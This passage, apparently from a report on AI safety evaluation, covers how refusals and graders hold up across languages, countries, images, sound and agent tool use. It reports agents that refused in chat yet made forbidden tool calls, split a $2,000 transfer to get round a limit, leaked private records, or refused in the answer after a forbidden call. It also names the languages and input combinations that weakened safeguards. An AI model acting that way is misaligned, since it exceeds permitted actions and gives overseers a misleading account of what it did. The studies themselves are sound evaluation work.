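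The institutes would have missed much of this if they had relied on the automatic grades. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first summary of the exercise, reports that those grades looked fairly comparable across languages. People found the discrepancies when they checked the grades.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show how large the error can be. For one model, the human reviewers judged 81 of 400 answers to requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property unacceptable, and the automatic grader caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. The models' failure rates were therefore 10% and 3% according to the grader, but 20% and 7.5% according to the reviewers. The true gap may be larger, because the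 reviewers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

A team can correct for the unacceptable answers a grader misses, but only if it measures the miss rate separately for each language. Measuring that rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 unacceptable answers. If one answer in ten is unacceptable, a native speaker has to read 1,000 answers to find that many, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. If only one in 100 is unacceptable, the speaker has to read 10,000. People can reduce this work by writing unacceptable answers themselves, though a grader might catch those more easily than a model's own mistakes.

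The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Other mistakes had more to do with language. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers tend to consider a blunt refusal impolite. The models' Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and the grader missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. In French, the two sets of grades matched on acceptability 97% of the time, but less often on what counted as a refusal.

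Some prompts stopped testing what their authors intended. A Malay translation turned a request to forge handwriting into a much more innocent request to copy it. The Cantonese reviewers judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so a model that supplied the poem would have done nothing wrong. A careful team can fix ordinary mistakes like these, but it takes someone who knows the language and the local law to notice them.

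The models didn't always answer in the language of the question. One answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time. Reviewers marked many answers to Telugu prompts as harmless because the answers were unrelated to the question. A high harmlessness score in a language where this happens is weak evidence that the model has learned to refuse.

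Disagreement between the graders was highest in Japanese and low in Swahili, so it didn't simply follow the amount of training text. The comparison between languages isn't quite fair, because the Cantonese and Farsi sets left out the attempts to get past the safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in other languages. Most languages had few reviewers, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. A later exercise on agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two automatic graders instead of one.

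### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

When a model gives an unsafe answer in Swahili, the cause may be a weak model, a hard prompt, the language itself, or something about that prompt in that language. Reviewers need to know which, because a small sample reveals a general weakness in Swahili but not one confined to particular prompts.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with a version of item response theory. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 commercial models, most of them at several settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers in total. They modelled the probability of a safe answer as

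P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

where α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. The counts in the table follow from the size of the experiment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values to estimate | Added by an 11th language |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general | 61 | 0 |
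| β | How hard the prompt is in English | 315 | 0 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt | 9 | 1 |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the configuration is in that language | 549 | 61 |
| τ | The extra difficulty of that prompt in that language | 2,835 | 315 |

Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 0.5. The model then answers safely 92% of the time in English and 90% of the time in a language with γ = 0.3 and no other differences. If the prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, the rate falls to 77%.

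If nearly all the τ values are close to zero, reviewers of one model need only γ and δ for a new language, and they can estimate both from a modest sample. If many τ values are large, the reviewers have to run every prompt again. Zhang and colleagues fit the τ values with a method that assumes most of them are near zero and moves them away only where the data strongly support it. This makes the estimates more stable but also biases the result somewhat towards finding transfer.

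They tested the model by having it predict results they had hidden from it. They report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe result gets a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| What they hid | AUC of the full model |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.940 |
| A whole language | 0.875 |
| All models from one developer | 0.834 |

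The result for a hidden language is good evidence for transfer. It is also close to 0.888, the score on the random fifth without τ in the model. This makes sense, because nobody can know the prompt-specific gaps of an untested language. Knowledge of which models are weak and which prompts are hard does carry over.

But an AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A model could fail three times as often in a new language as in English, and the AUC could stay the same. So the clinic could use English results to choose the riskiest questions for a Swahili test, but it would still have to run the test to find out how often the model fails.

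When Zhang and colleagues held out all of one developer's models, their method did worse than a simple lookup of how other developers' models had done on the same prompt in the same language. The lookup scored 0.863. If someone has already tested other models in a language, those results may therefore be the best available forecast for a new model.

Models that refused requests involving one kind of harm generally refused the others, so the 315 requests seemed to measure one shared trait. This fits the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The evidence for a single trait was weaker on XSafety, a second collection of multilingual prompts, where the measure of one-dimensionality barely passed the usual threshold.

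### Languages that are safer than English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, although earlier studies had led researchers to expect more failures in low-resource languages. GPT models did often fail most in Swahili or Javanese. But the 16 configurations of Grok, a family of models from xAI, gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

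Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers to see whether a failure to understand the Bengali could explain the results, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. They have no explanation for the mechanism.

The number 22 overstates how common the pattern is. The 22 cases are all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude, and many of these are the same model at different settings. When the team repeated the test on XSafety, they again found 22 cases, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations replaced eight of the Grok ones. So the direction of the gap depends on the prompts as well as the developer. A reviewer who tested only the lowest-resource language, assuming it was the worst case, would have misjudged many of these models.

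The models were consistently less predictable in low-resource languages. The same prompt more often got a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Reviewers therefore need to run each prompt more times in these languages to be equally sure of the result.

The prompt-specific gaps were also most common in Javanese and Swahili. Of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues had not selected for stability across languages, 44% were harder in Javanese than the language's general difficulty would suggest, and 34% in Swahili, against 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in requests about physical things, such as theft and weapons, with fewer in more abstract subjects such as discrimination.

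Bad translation explains some of the worst cases but only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible, and found notable problems in another 66. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps, the native speakers thought 12 had a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution. This sample is too small to show how often culture is the reason for a gap.

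For six of the ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the people who checked the automatic grader read the answers through Google Translate. They agreed with the grader at least 93% of the time overall, but they read only 30 answers per language, so a grader with a serious weakness in one language could still pass.

### Harms specific to a country

Translated prompts can't reveal dangers that exist only in one country. In South Korea, for example, tenants often pay a very large deposit instead of rent, and this system, called *jeonse*, has its own kinds of fraud. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers such local harms in ten countries, with one language per country. AI models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country, who had lived there for at least 15 years, chose what to keep. For each country, the benchmark has 450 disguised harmful requests and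 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where this is disrespectful.

Ten leading models from 2025 and early 2026 gave unsafe answers, on average, to 34.5% of the harmful requests for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. These rates are high because the benchmark includes only requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from another model. Mistral Large 3 gave unsafe answers 98.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.8% of the time.

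A calculation from the published scores suggests that the model accounts for about 90% of the variation in these failure rates, and the country for only about 4%. Contreras found nearly the reverse for domains, with the domain mattering much more than the model. Much of the model's share comes from four models that fail almost always or almost never. Among the other six, the model accounts for about half of the variation, the country for about a third, and the combination of model and country for the rest.

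For a reviewer checking only one model, the spread between countries within that model matters more. The reviewer can put this spread into the partial pooling formula to estimate how many trials in a new country the results from the other countries can replace.

| Model | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Trials that other countries replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% (United States) | 80.0% (UAE) | about 7 |
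| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% (Türkiye) | 63.8% (UAE) | about 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% (United States, Indonesia) | 9.1% (UAE) | about 39 |

These are rough figures from ten countries, and some of the spread comes from differences between the prompts. Even 39 trials reveal little about a model that fails as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4.5, because at its average failure rate they would contain about one failure. A team that tested Claude Opus 4.6 in every country except the UAE would have seen no failure rate above 7.1% and missed the UAE's rate of 21.1%. Results from other models could have warned the team, since the UAE also had the highest failure rate for six of the other nine models.

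A model may be less safe in a language because it is worse at that language. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving the ten models 500 general knowledge questions in each language and comparing accuracy with failure rates. Over the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so higher accuracy went with fewer failures. They then adjusted both measures for each model's average and each language's average, to test whether a model that is unusually good at Korean, for example, relative to those averages is also unusually safe in it. The correlation shrank to −0.03.

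A reviewer therefore can't use a quick test of language ability in place of a safety test. But this result doesn't show that ability is irrelevant to safety, because ability varied little across the ten languages. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and with 500 questions some of that difference was noise. None of the ten was a low-resource language, and the relation might be much stronger for a language that a model handles poorly.

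Other results from the same benchmark suggest that local knowledge is harder to transfer than language. The models noticed the cultural mistake in 69.5% of the American requests but only 37.7% of the Indian ones. Choi and colleagues also tested the cultural requests in English for seven countries. The average hardly changed, and no country moved by more than about 6 points. Translating the requests into English would therefore have closed little of the gap between India and the United States.

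Harmful requests about a locally specific danger, such as *jeonse* fraud, succeeded only 1.1 percentage points more often than requests about dangers common to all ten countries. This is some evidence that refusal transfers across kinds of crime, because the models refused unfamiliar kinds about as often as familiar ones. However, the requests about common dangers also contained local details, so the comparison may understate the difference.

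Grok's results show the risk of applying findings about one generation of a model to the next. The Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worst in English. When Choi and colleagues tested Grok 4.20, its failure rate was 3.1% for the United States and between 21% and 48% everywhere else. The prompts were different, so it isn't clear whether the model or the test caused the change. Either way, a reviewer who trusted the older result would have looked for problems in the wrong language.

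### The internal signal for harm

All of these studies look at what models write. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked instead at the numbers inside small open models as they processed harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Harmful and harmless English requests tend to land in different places. Oppong and colleagues calculated the average position of each group, and they call the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one the English refusal direction.

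They then drew the same kind of arrow for each African language and measured how far it pointed the same way:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Here r is an arrow and the dot is the dot product, which is large when two arrows point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is wider than a right angle. A retained share of 100% means the other language's arrow extends as far in the English direction as the English arrow does.

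For nearly every pair of model and language, the retained share was below 10%, and it was often negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. In a Mistral model of similar size, the share for Swahili was −7%, so the transfer that worked in the Llama model did not work there.

The team also rewrote the literal translations to sound natural in the local culture. Within each language, the arrows for the literal and rewritten versions were almost identical, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Cultural phrasing therefore explains little of the weak link to English in these models.

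Oppong and colleagues conclude that current multilingual safety training is superficial. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they didn't check whether the models refused. A model could recognise harm in Hausa through a different internal direction and still refuse. They also note that other researchers have found a refusal direction that works across many languages, mostly ones with more text. Still, the result should worry a reviewer who expects transfer because the weights are shared. These models use the same weights for English and Twi, but apparently don't process harmful requests in the two languages through the same mechanism.

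Earlier studies give mixed evidence that training transfers across languages. Oppong and colleagues cite studies in which training a model on preferences in English also made it refuse harmful requests in other languages. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which safety training helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. English-only training can therefore help in other languages and still leave the largest gaps in the languages for which reviewers have the fewest judges.

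### Small open models and leading models

The most visible failures in the institutes' exercise, such as nonsense and answers in the wrong language, occur mainly in weaker models. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for particular countries, most of them much smaller than the leading ones. CroissantLLM, a French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of the harmful requests, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. The ten leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. A low rate of unsafe answers from a small model may therefore mean only that it didn't understand the requests, whereas from a leading model it is much more likely to reflect real refusals.

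Leading models are still uneven across languages and countries, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 show. Automatic graders also still need to be checked. GPT-5.2, a far newer grader than the one in the institutes' exercise, agreed with human reviewers on 82.9% of the harmful requests that Choi and colleagues sampled from seven countries. They did not check its grading for the other three countries.

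The internal measurements are the hardest to extend to other models. Oppong and colleagues studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models trained on more multilingual text may connect languages much better. Only the developers of closed models could repeat the measurements on them. The behavioural tests of commercial models don't show how well those models handle Twi, Hausa or Amharic, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues included these languages. Zhang and colleagues included Swahili, but only for harmful requests, so the clinic in Mombasa would still have to commission its own test of medical advice.

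## Images, sound and video

The clinic's patients also send photographs, and some would probably rather record a voice message than type. Its reviewers could check the model only on text, but whether the results hold for pictures and speech depends partly on how a picture or a sound gets into the model.

### How a new kind of input reaches the model

Most models that accept pictures are language models with extra parts that process the picture first. An *encoder* turns the picture into lists of numbers, a *projector* converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes picture and text together (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*). *Omni-modal* models, which also take sound and video, typically have an encoder and a projector for each type. Some developers instead train a single network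 on several types of data from the start.

Safety training mostly uses text. D'Incà and colleagues say that harmful pictures are much harder to collect than harmful sentences, so a model typically inherits its refusals from the language model inside it. These refusals carry over to a photograph of a weapon if the projector places it close to the words for a weapon, where the language model has learned to refuse, but not if it places the photograph somewhere safety training didn't cover. Training on all types of input together might bring their representations closer, but a network that learns to refuse only from text examples could still have the same gap.

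Reviewers have to check each type of input on its own, inputs whose meaning emerges only when they are combined, and each type of output.

### One type of input at a time

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 520 harmful written requests and presented each one as black text on a white image, as the same text in a short video, and as speech from a synthetic voice. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open omni-modal model, refused about 97% of the requests when the whole request came in a single form. In another test, three models received requests from HarmBench as text and as speech. The first model refused 81% of the text requests and 84% of the spoken ones, the second refused 84% and 79%, and the third refused 78% and 76%.

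The signals inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fit these results. In the study of African languages, less than 10% of the English signal for harm usually remained in the other language. By the same formula, Wang and colleagues' figures imply that about 98% of the text signal remains in speech, 89% in pictures of words and 76% in video. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but inside these models a spoken English sentence seems much closer to a written English one than a written Twi sentence does.

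The best case for transfer comes from *OMNIGUARD*, by Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025). They built a *guardrail*, a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe, gave it safety examples in three of the four types, and tested it on the fourth. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe items the guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Type of content | F1 when safety training included this type | F1 when it didn't |
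|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Pictures | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The average over all four rows falls only from 77.5 to 75.8. (Zhu and colleagues give 81.8 and 79.4, but those averages leave out audio.) The audio result is odd because one of the versions trained with audio had no text examples and did badly on speech made from text. Written examples apparently help a guardrail with spoken ones.

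This is good evidence that safety training carries over between types of input, at least in a model that already understands them all. The guardrail started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which could already process all four types, so only the safety examples were missing. The test also measures whether a guardrail recognises harmful content, but the clinic needs to know what its model will say to the patient.

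### What converted tests miss

Converting a text test into speech or pictures takes little work and lets reviewers compare the same requests in two forms. But the converted test contains only what was in the text. A synthetic voice reading a typed sentence doesn't cry, slur its words or get interrupted by someone else in the room. A patient might gasp for breath while saying that she feels fine, and a test converted from her typed words would leave out the gasp.

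When Zhu and colleagues tested their guardrail, it had an F1 score of 87.8 on speech made from a text benchmark and 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech that was originally audio. GPT-4o scored 81.6 and 38.7. Some of the gap may come from the mix of items, since F1 tends to be lower when unsafe items are rare. Even so, a reviewer who had only the converted test would have greatly overestimated both systems.

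Pictures of words have a similar problem, because they test whether a model can read. A model that refuses a harmful sentence in a picture may still misjudge a photograph with no writing in it. When Wang and colleagues used an image generator to illustrate the requests instead, the model's internal representation was much less like the one for the original text. They attribute this to the generator changing the meaning, so they avoided such pictures. That makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves out images like the photographs of rashes that the clinic's patients send. The videos also contained no movement, only words on a screen with a blank second before and after.

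### Harmless apart, unsafe together

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a person who writes "I want to fly" and attaches a photograph of someone standing on a rooftop. A good answer to the sentence alone might mention flying lessons or paragliding, and a good answer to a request to describe the photograph would cover the roof and the view. Together they may mean that somebody is about to jump, and an answer about paragliding would be terrible. The model should ask whether the person is safe and tell them where to get immediate help.

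A reviewer could test a thousand sentences and a thousand photographs separately without noticing this failure. A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat every rooftop photograph as an emergency, which would make it useless to a roofer. A test therefore needs at least three cases: the sentence with an ordinary picture, the photograph with an ordinary question, and the two together. Someone also has to decide what a good answer to the combination is, because neither the sentence nor the photograph determines it alone.

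Wang and colleagues tested combinations of input types by splitting the meaning of each request across two or three of them, so that the model had to put the parts together to understand it. Their test set has 520 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, each in 11 versions, for a total of 11,220 items. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 79% of the harmful requests that combined text with a picture, 84% with sound, and 74% with video, an average of 79%. At that average, about 110 of the 520 harmful requests would get through, compared with about 16 at a refusal rate of 97%. A second open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, refused only about half of the combined requests.

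To explain the drop, they measured the signal along the model's refusal direction, as in the study of African languages, and tracked it across layers. With a single type of input, the signal stayed above 90% of its normal strength from layer 16 on. With combined inputs, it rose to about 95% by layer 12, fell sharply, and recovered only to about 70%. The difference between harmful and harmless inputs still pointed roughly the same way as in text, about 40 degrees off, but it was only 45–72% as long. Wang and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation to the change in length and 10% to direction. On this account, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction is often too weak to make it refuse.

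If that is right, strengthening the signal should restore the refusals, and it did. When the researchers added a small amount of the refusal direction taken from text, refusals of combined requests rose from 79% to 92%, while the share of harmless requests that the model accepted fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding five times as much produced nearly 100% refusals but also made the model reject 61% of the harmless requests. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports much the same pattern for pictures with text. D'Incà and colleagues also found that a direction taken from text increased refusals of harmful pictures, but at one layer of a Gemma model it made the model reject 96% of safe inputs too, because pictures of any kind pushed its internal state towards refusal. Reviewers therefore need to test such a repair on many harmless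 pictures.

Wang and colleagues discuss a weakness in their experiment. The single-modality inputs contained whole requests, while the combined inputs split requests into pieces, so the splitting alone could have caused the drop. They answer that a model has to connect such pieces in real use, and that the weakening follows a regular pattern rather than appearing random. They suggest a comparison with inputs in which every part contains the full request. Splitting a request in two within plain text would be another useful control. Until someone runs such controls, the drop from 97% to 79% is solid evidence that reviewers must test combinations, but weaker evidence that mixing modalities is the cause.

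*MMAligner* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests in text and equivalent requests that include a picture. In four open models, the refusal rate was on average 32 percentage points lower when the request included a picture. Two closed models showed a similar gap, with rates falling from 83% to 57% in one and from 69% to 47% in the other.

A guardrail can improve on each type of input alone and still get worse on combinations. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of their guardrail on only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and it improved on text, pictures, video and audio. But it got worse on video with text and on audio with text, which a developer who checked only the separate scores would have missed. A version that also learned from written explanations improved on these combinations as well.

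### Text outputs and image outputs

When a model produces pictures, reviewers must check those too, and the list of harms differs from the one for text. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven categories of harm for pictures and nine for text. Cybersecurity, privacy and financial scams appear only on the text list, while violations of legal rights appear only on the picture list. The benchmark has 6,802 test cases in seven tasks, and three AI judges decide whether each output is unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outputs for two commercial systems from 2025.

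| What the user supplies | Output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed request | Text | 6.2 | 36.4 |
| A picture of the written request | Text | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| A picture and a typed question | Text | 12.7 | 36.0 |
| A typed request | Picture | 26.4 | 44.0 |
| One picture to edit | Picture | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Two pictures to combine | Picture | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| A series of edits | Picture | 31.3 | 53.9 |

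GPT-5's unsafe rate averages 8.1% for text outputs and 30.4% for picture outputs. Lee and colleagues give the picture figure as 32.97%, but this is probably a mistake, since it matches the average of Gemini's three text scores rather than their own task scores for GPT-5's pictures.

The first three rows resemble the omni-modal results. GPT-5 did about equally well whether the request was typed or shown in a picture, but its unsafe rate roughly doubled when the meaning was split between the two. Gemini 2.5 showed no such increase over typed requests.

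The gap between text and picture outputs is only approximate, because the two groups of tasks use different harmful targets, and the picture targets may be harder. Its size also depends on the judge. For GPT-5, one judge's ratings gave average unsafe rates of 3.4% for text and 31.9% for pictures, while another's gave 15.2% and 33.6%. Lee and colleagues found that each judge agrees closely with people on which systems and tasks are worse, so a single judge is good enough for a ranking, but not for estimating a failure rate. By all three judges' ratings, GPT-5's pictures were still at least twice as likely to be unsafe as its text.

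There is good reason to expect a gap between how these products handle text and pictures. When GPT-5 refused a text request, the model itself usually declined, but all of its picture refusals came from the surrounding system blocking the request. Gemini's text and pictures came from two different models under one product name. The argument for sampling depends on a single set of weights producing all of the behaviour, which is at least partly untrue of these products. A reviewer of the text outputs would therefore hardly have tested the safeguards for pictures.

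Results for the open model Show-o and its successor Show-o2, which uses a different language model, also suggest that the safety of text and picture outputs can change separately. On typed requests, the unsafe rate for text rose from 15.5% in Show-o to 54.1% in Show-o2, while the rate for pictures rose only from 60.6% to 65.8%.

When combining pictures, open models produced unsafe outputs 28% of the time on average, compared with 39% for commercial models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often couldn't parse the instructions and produced something arbitrary and harmless. If so, a more capable successor could do worse on the combinations that its predecessor passed. *UniSAFE* does not cover sound, so it gives no comparable figure for spoken answers, where a reviewer would also have to judge the voice.

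### Whether a modality adds or multiplies

Text, pictures, sound and video can occur in 15 combinations: four alone, six pairs, four triples and all four together. A fifth type of input would raise the total to 31. Reviewers would need one extra check if each type behaved the same alone and combined with others, but 16 if each combination could cause its own unexpected behaviour.

For a new type of input that mostly carries words, such as speech, the evidence supports adding five checks rather than one or 16. One checks the input alone, and a converted test and a modest sample of real recordings may be enough for that. The other four pair it with each existing type. The refusal results give reviewers good reason to test every pair, as pairwise coverage would require, and the damaged photographs and questions in *M3-Test* also suggest doing so. Adding a third type of input to a pair could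 still cause failures that no pair reveals.

Reviewers would have to repeat those five checks in every domain and language if the loss from combining inputs varied between them. Safety does seem to vary with the subject. In *UniSAFE*, the models were weak on illicit and dangerous content in both text and pictures, but they were particularly weak on violence in pictures. None of these experiments varied the language along with the type of input, so combinations such as a Swahili voice message with a photograph of a rash remain untested.

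A new type of output makes more work for reviewers than a new type of input. It can cause different harms, it needs different judges and often different safeguards, and reviewers have to test it with each kind of input that can lead to it. If the clinic's app starts drawing diagrams of how to dress a wound, the reviewers can reuse their list of patients' questions, but they will need somebody to check the drawings.

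## Tools and multi-step tasks

The Mombasa clinic's app can book appointments as well as answer questions, and a reviewer can't judge a booking by reading the conversation. The model makes it by calling a *tool*, a program that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. A call to the booking tool has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the tool along with the patient's message. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as a patient number, a doctor and a date.
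2. The model writes a call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and a value for each detail.
3. The software runs the call, and the booking appears in the clinic's calendar.
4. The software adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model either writes another call or answers the patient.

A model that repeats these steps to finish a task is an agent. The patient sees only the final answer, perhaps "You're booked in with Dr Otieno", which reads the same whether the call contained tomorrow's date, a date three weeks away or another patient's number. The call also changes the calendar before anyone reads the answer, whereas a harmful sentence has no effect until somebody acts on it. In a longer task, the model builds on the results of its earlier calls, so one wrong value can make every later step wrong.

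### Tools that the developer has never seen

Reviewers can't list every tool a model might use, as they can with the world's thousands of languages, because users attach tools that the model's developer has never seen. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and other developers have since adopted. Anyone who describes a tool in the standard format can connect it to any product that supports the standard. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 project, ToolLLM, that worked with more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. There are presumably far more tools today, but many are private, so no public list could be complete.

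The sampling methods that work for languages are less reliable for tools. Reviewers can test twenty languages drawn at random to put a limit on failures in the rest, but they can't draw at random from the tools that people will write next year. A covering array also needs a list of values, so it can't include tools that don't exist yet. And a tool's owner can change what the tool does after the review without changing its description.

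Reviewers could instead group tools by what they do, such as reading private data, spending money or deleting files, and test a few from each group. This works if a model uses an unfamiliar payment tool the same way it uses the ones tested.

### Whether a refusal in chat carries over

Reviewers need to know whether behaviour transfers from chat to tools before they ask whether it transfers from one tool to another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions, one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply, so each model received 384 harmful requests in each version.

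The models had five tools in each domain, such as one for changing a student's grade. For each of the 20 tools, Gupta and colleagues wrote a rule that defined a forbidden use, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. A program then checked the models' calls against the rules without running them, so each test ended before a call could take effect.

The table gives the results with tools but no extra pressure. The last column follows from the published rates.

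| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call if it had refused the request in chat, so refusals transfer to some extent. But for Qwen, the rate of unsafe calls fell only from 62% to 52%, which doesn't help a reviewer much. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to use tools to carry out a request it had refused.

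Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. A version that called tools more often might do much worse.

Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in the tool versions but not in the chat versions, so the wording differed as well as the tools. They accept that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. Rewording a request can also get past a refusal in plain chat, so some of the gap might have appeared without any tools.

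In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) avoided this problem by using identical prompts with and without tools. They tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on a single task in a simulated bank. The models had to transfer money without exceeding $1,000 per transfer or splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. The 1,500 runs used ordinary requests rather than attacks, though some included a complication, such as an emergency or a description of the transfer as an internal adjustment.

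A run with tools counted as a failure if the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer. The failure rate ranged from 0% for Mistral on plain requests to 85% for Llama on internal adjustments. In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in chat, but its results section contradicts this. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the chat runs involving an emergency, and its failure rate with tools was also 18%, so the tools made no measurable difference there. The paper is also comparing advice with actions, since a model without tools can't transfer anything. One task and two old models can't show how agents behave in general. Still, Llama broke the limit or tried to in 63% of the plainest runs, even though its instructions included the limit.

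### Refusals that follow a forbidden call

A model can also make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in its final answer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. They ran 17,420 tests in six domains, including pharmaceuticals, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had seven requests that the model should refuse and two legitimate ones to check the scoring. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the model requested, and any attempt at a forbidden call, such as one for patient records, counted as a failure.

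Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models both made a forbidden call and refused in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs. A reviewer who graded only the answers would have passed all 266, although the model had made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but they scored the answer that came after the calls. In some of these runs, the model may have looked up the records, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. That is better than leaking them, though in a hospital the lookup itself could breach privacy rules. More often, the model leaked the data in its answer, where a reviewer could have caught it. With neutral instructions, Claude made a forbidden call and then revealed private data in 11% of runs, and GLM did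 so in 57%.

Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with neutral instructions, compared with 21–33% for the other models. But it called no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. As with Command R, a good score here mostly means that the model called no tools.

The results offer some support for sampling across domains. A calculation from the published rates suggests that the model accounts for about 61% of the variation, the domain for 31%, and the combination of the two for less than 10%. A reviewer who knew a model's average and how hard each domain was for models generally could therefore guess its rate in a domain to within about 7 percentage points. The largest error would be for GPT-5.2 in computer infrastructure, where it did 22 points better than expected.

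Running the tests cost about $120, or less than a cent each, and software scored the results. Most of the work went into the rules, and anyone who adds a tool has to decide what counts as misusing it. Cartagena and Teixeira also wrote 859 automated tests to check the scoring. The legitimate requests still triggered the rules in 3.8% of runs, and in 14.2% of runs with DeepSeek, which tended to call more tools than it needed.

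### Instructions and the surrounding product

A few sentences of instructions changed these results greatly. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the instructions stressed safety and in 16% when they encouraged tool use. Businesses write such instructions, usually after the developer has finished its review. The developer's results may therefore be a poor guide to how a product with different instructions will behave.

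The rest of the product matters too. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API) that researchers usually use to test models. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without on both, collecting 4,812 answers.

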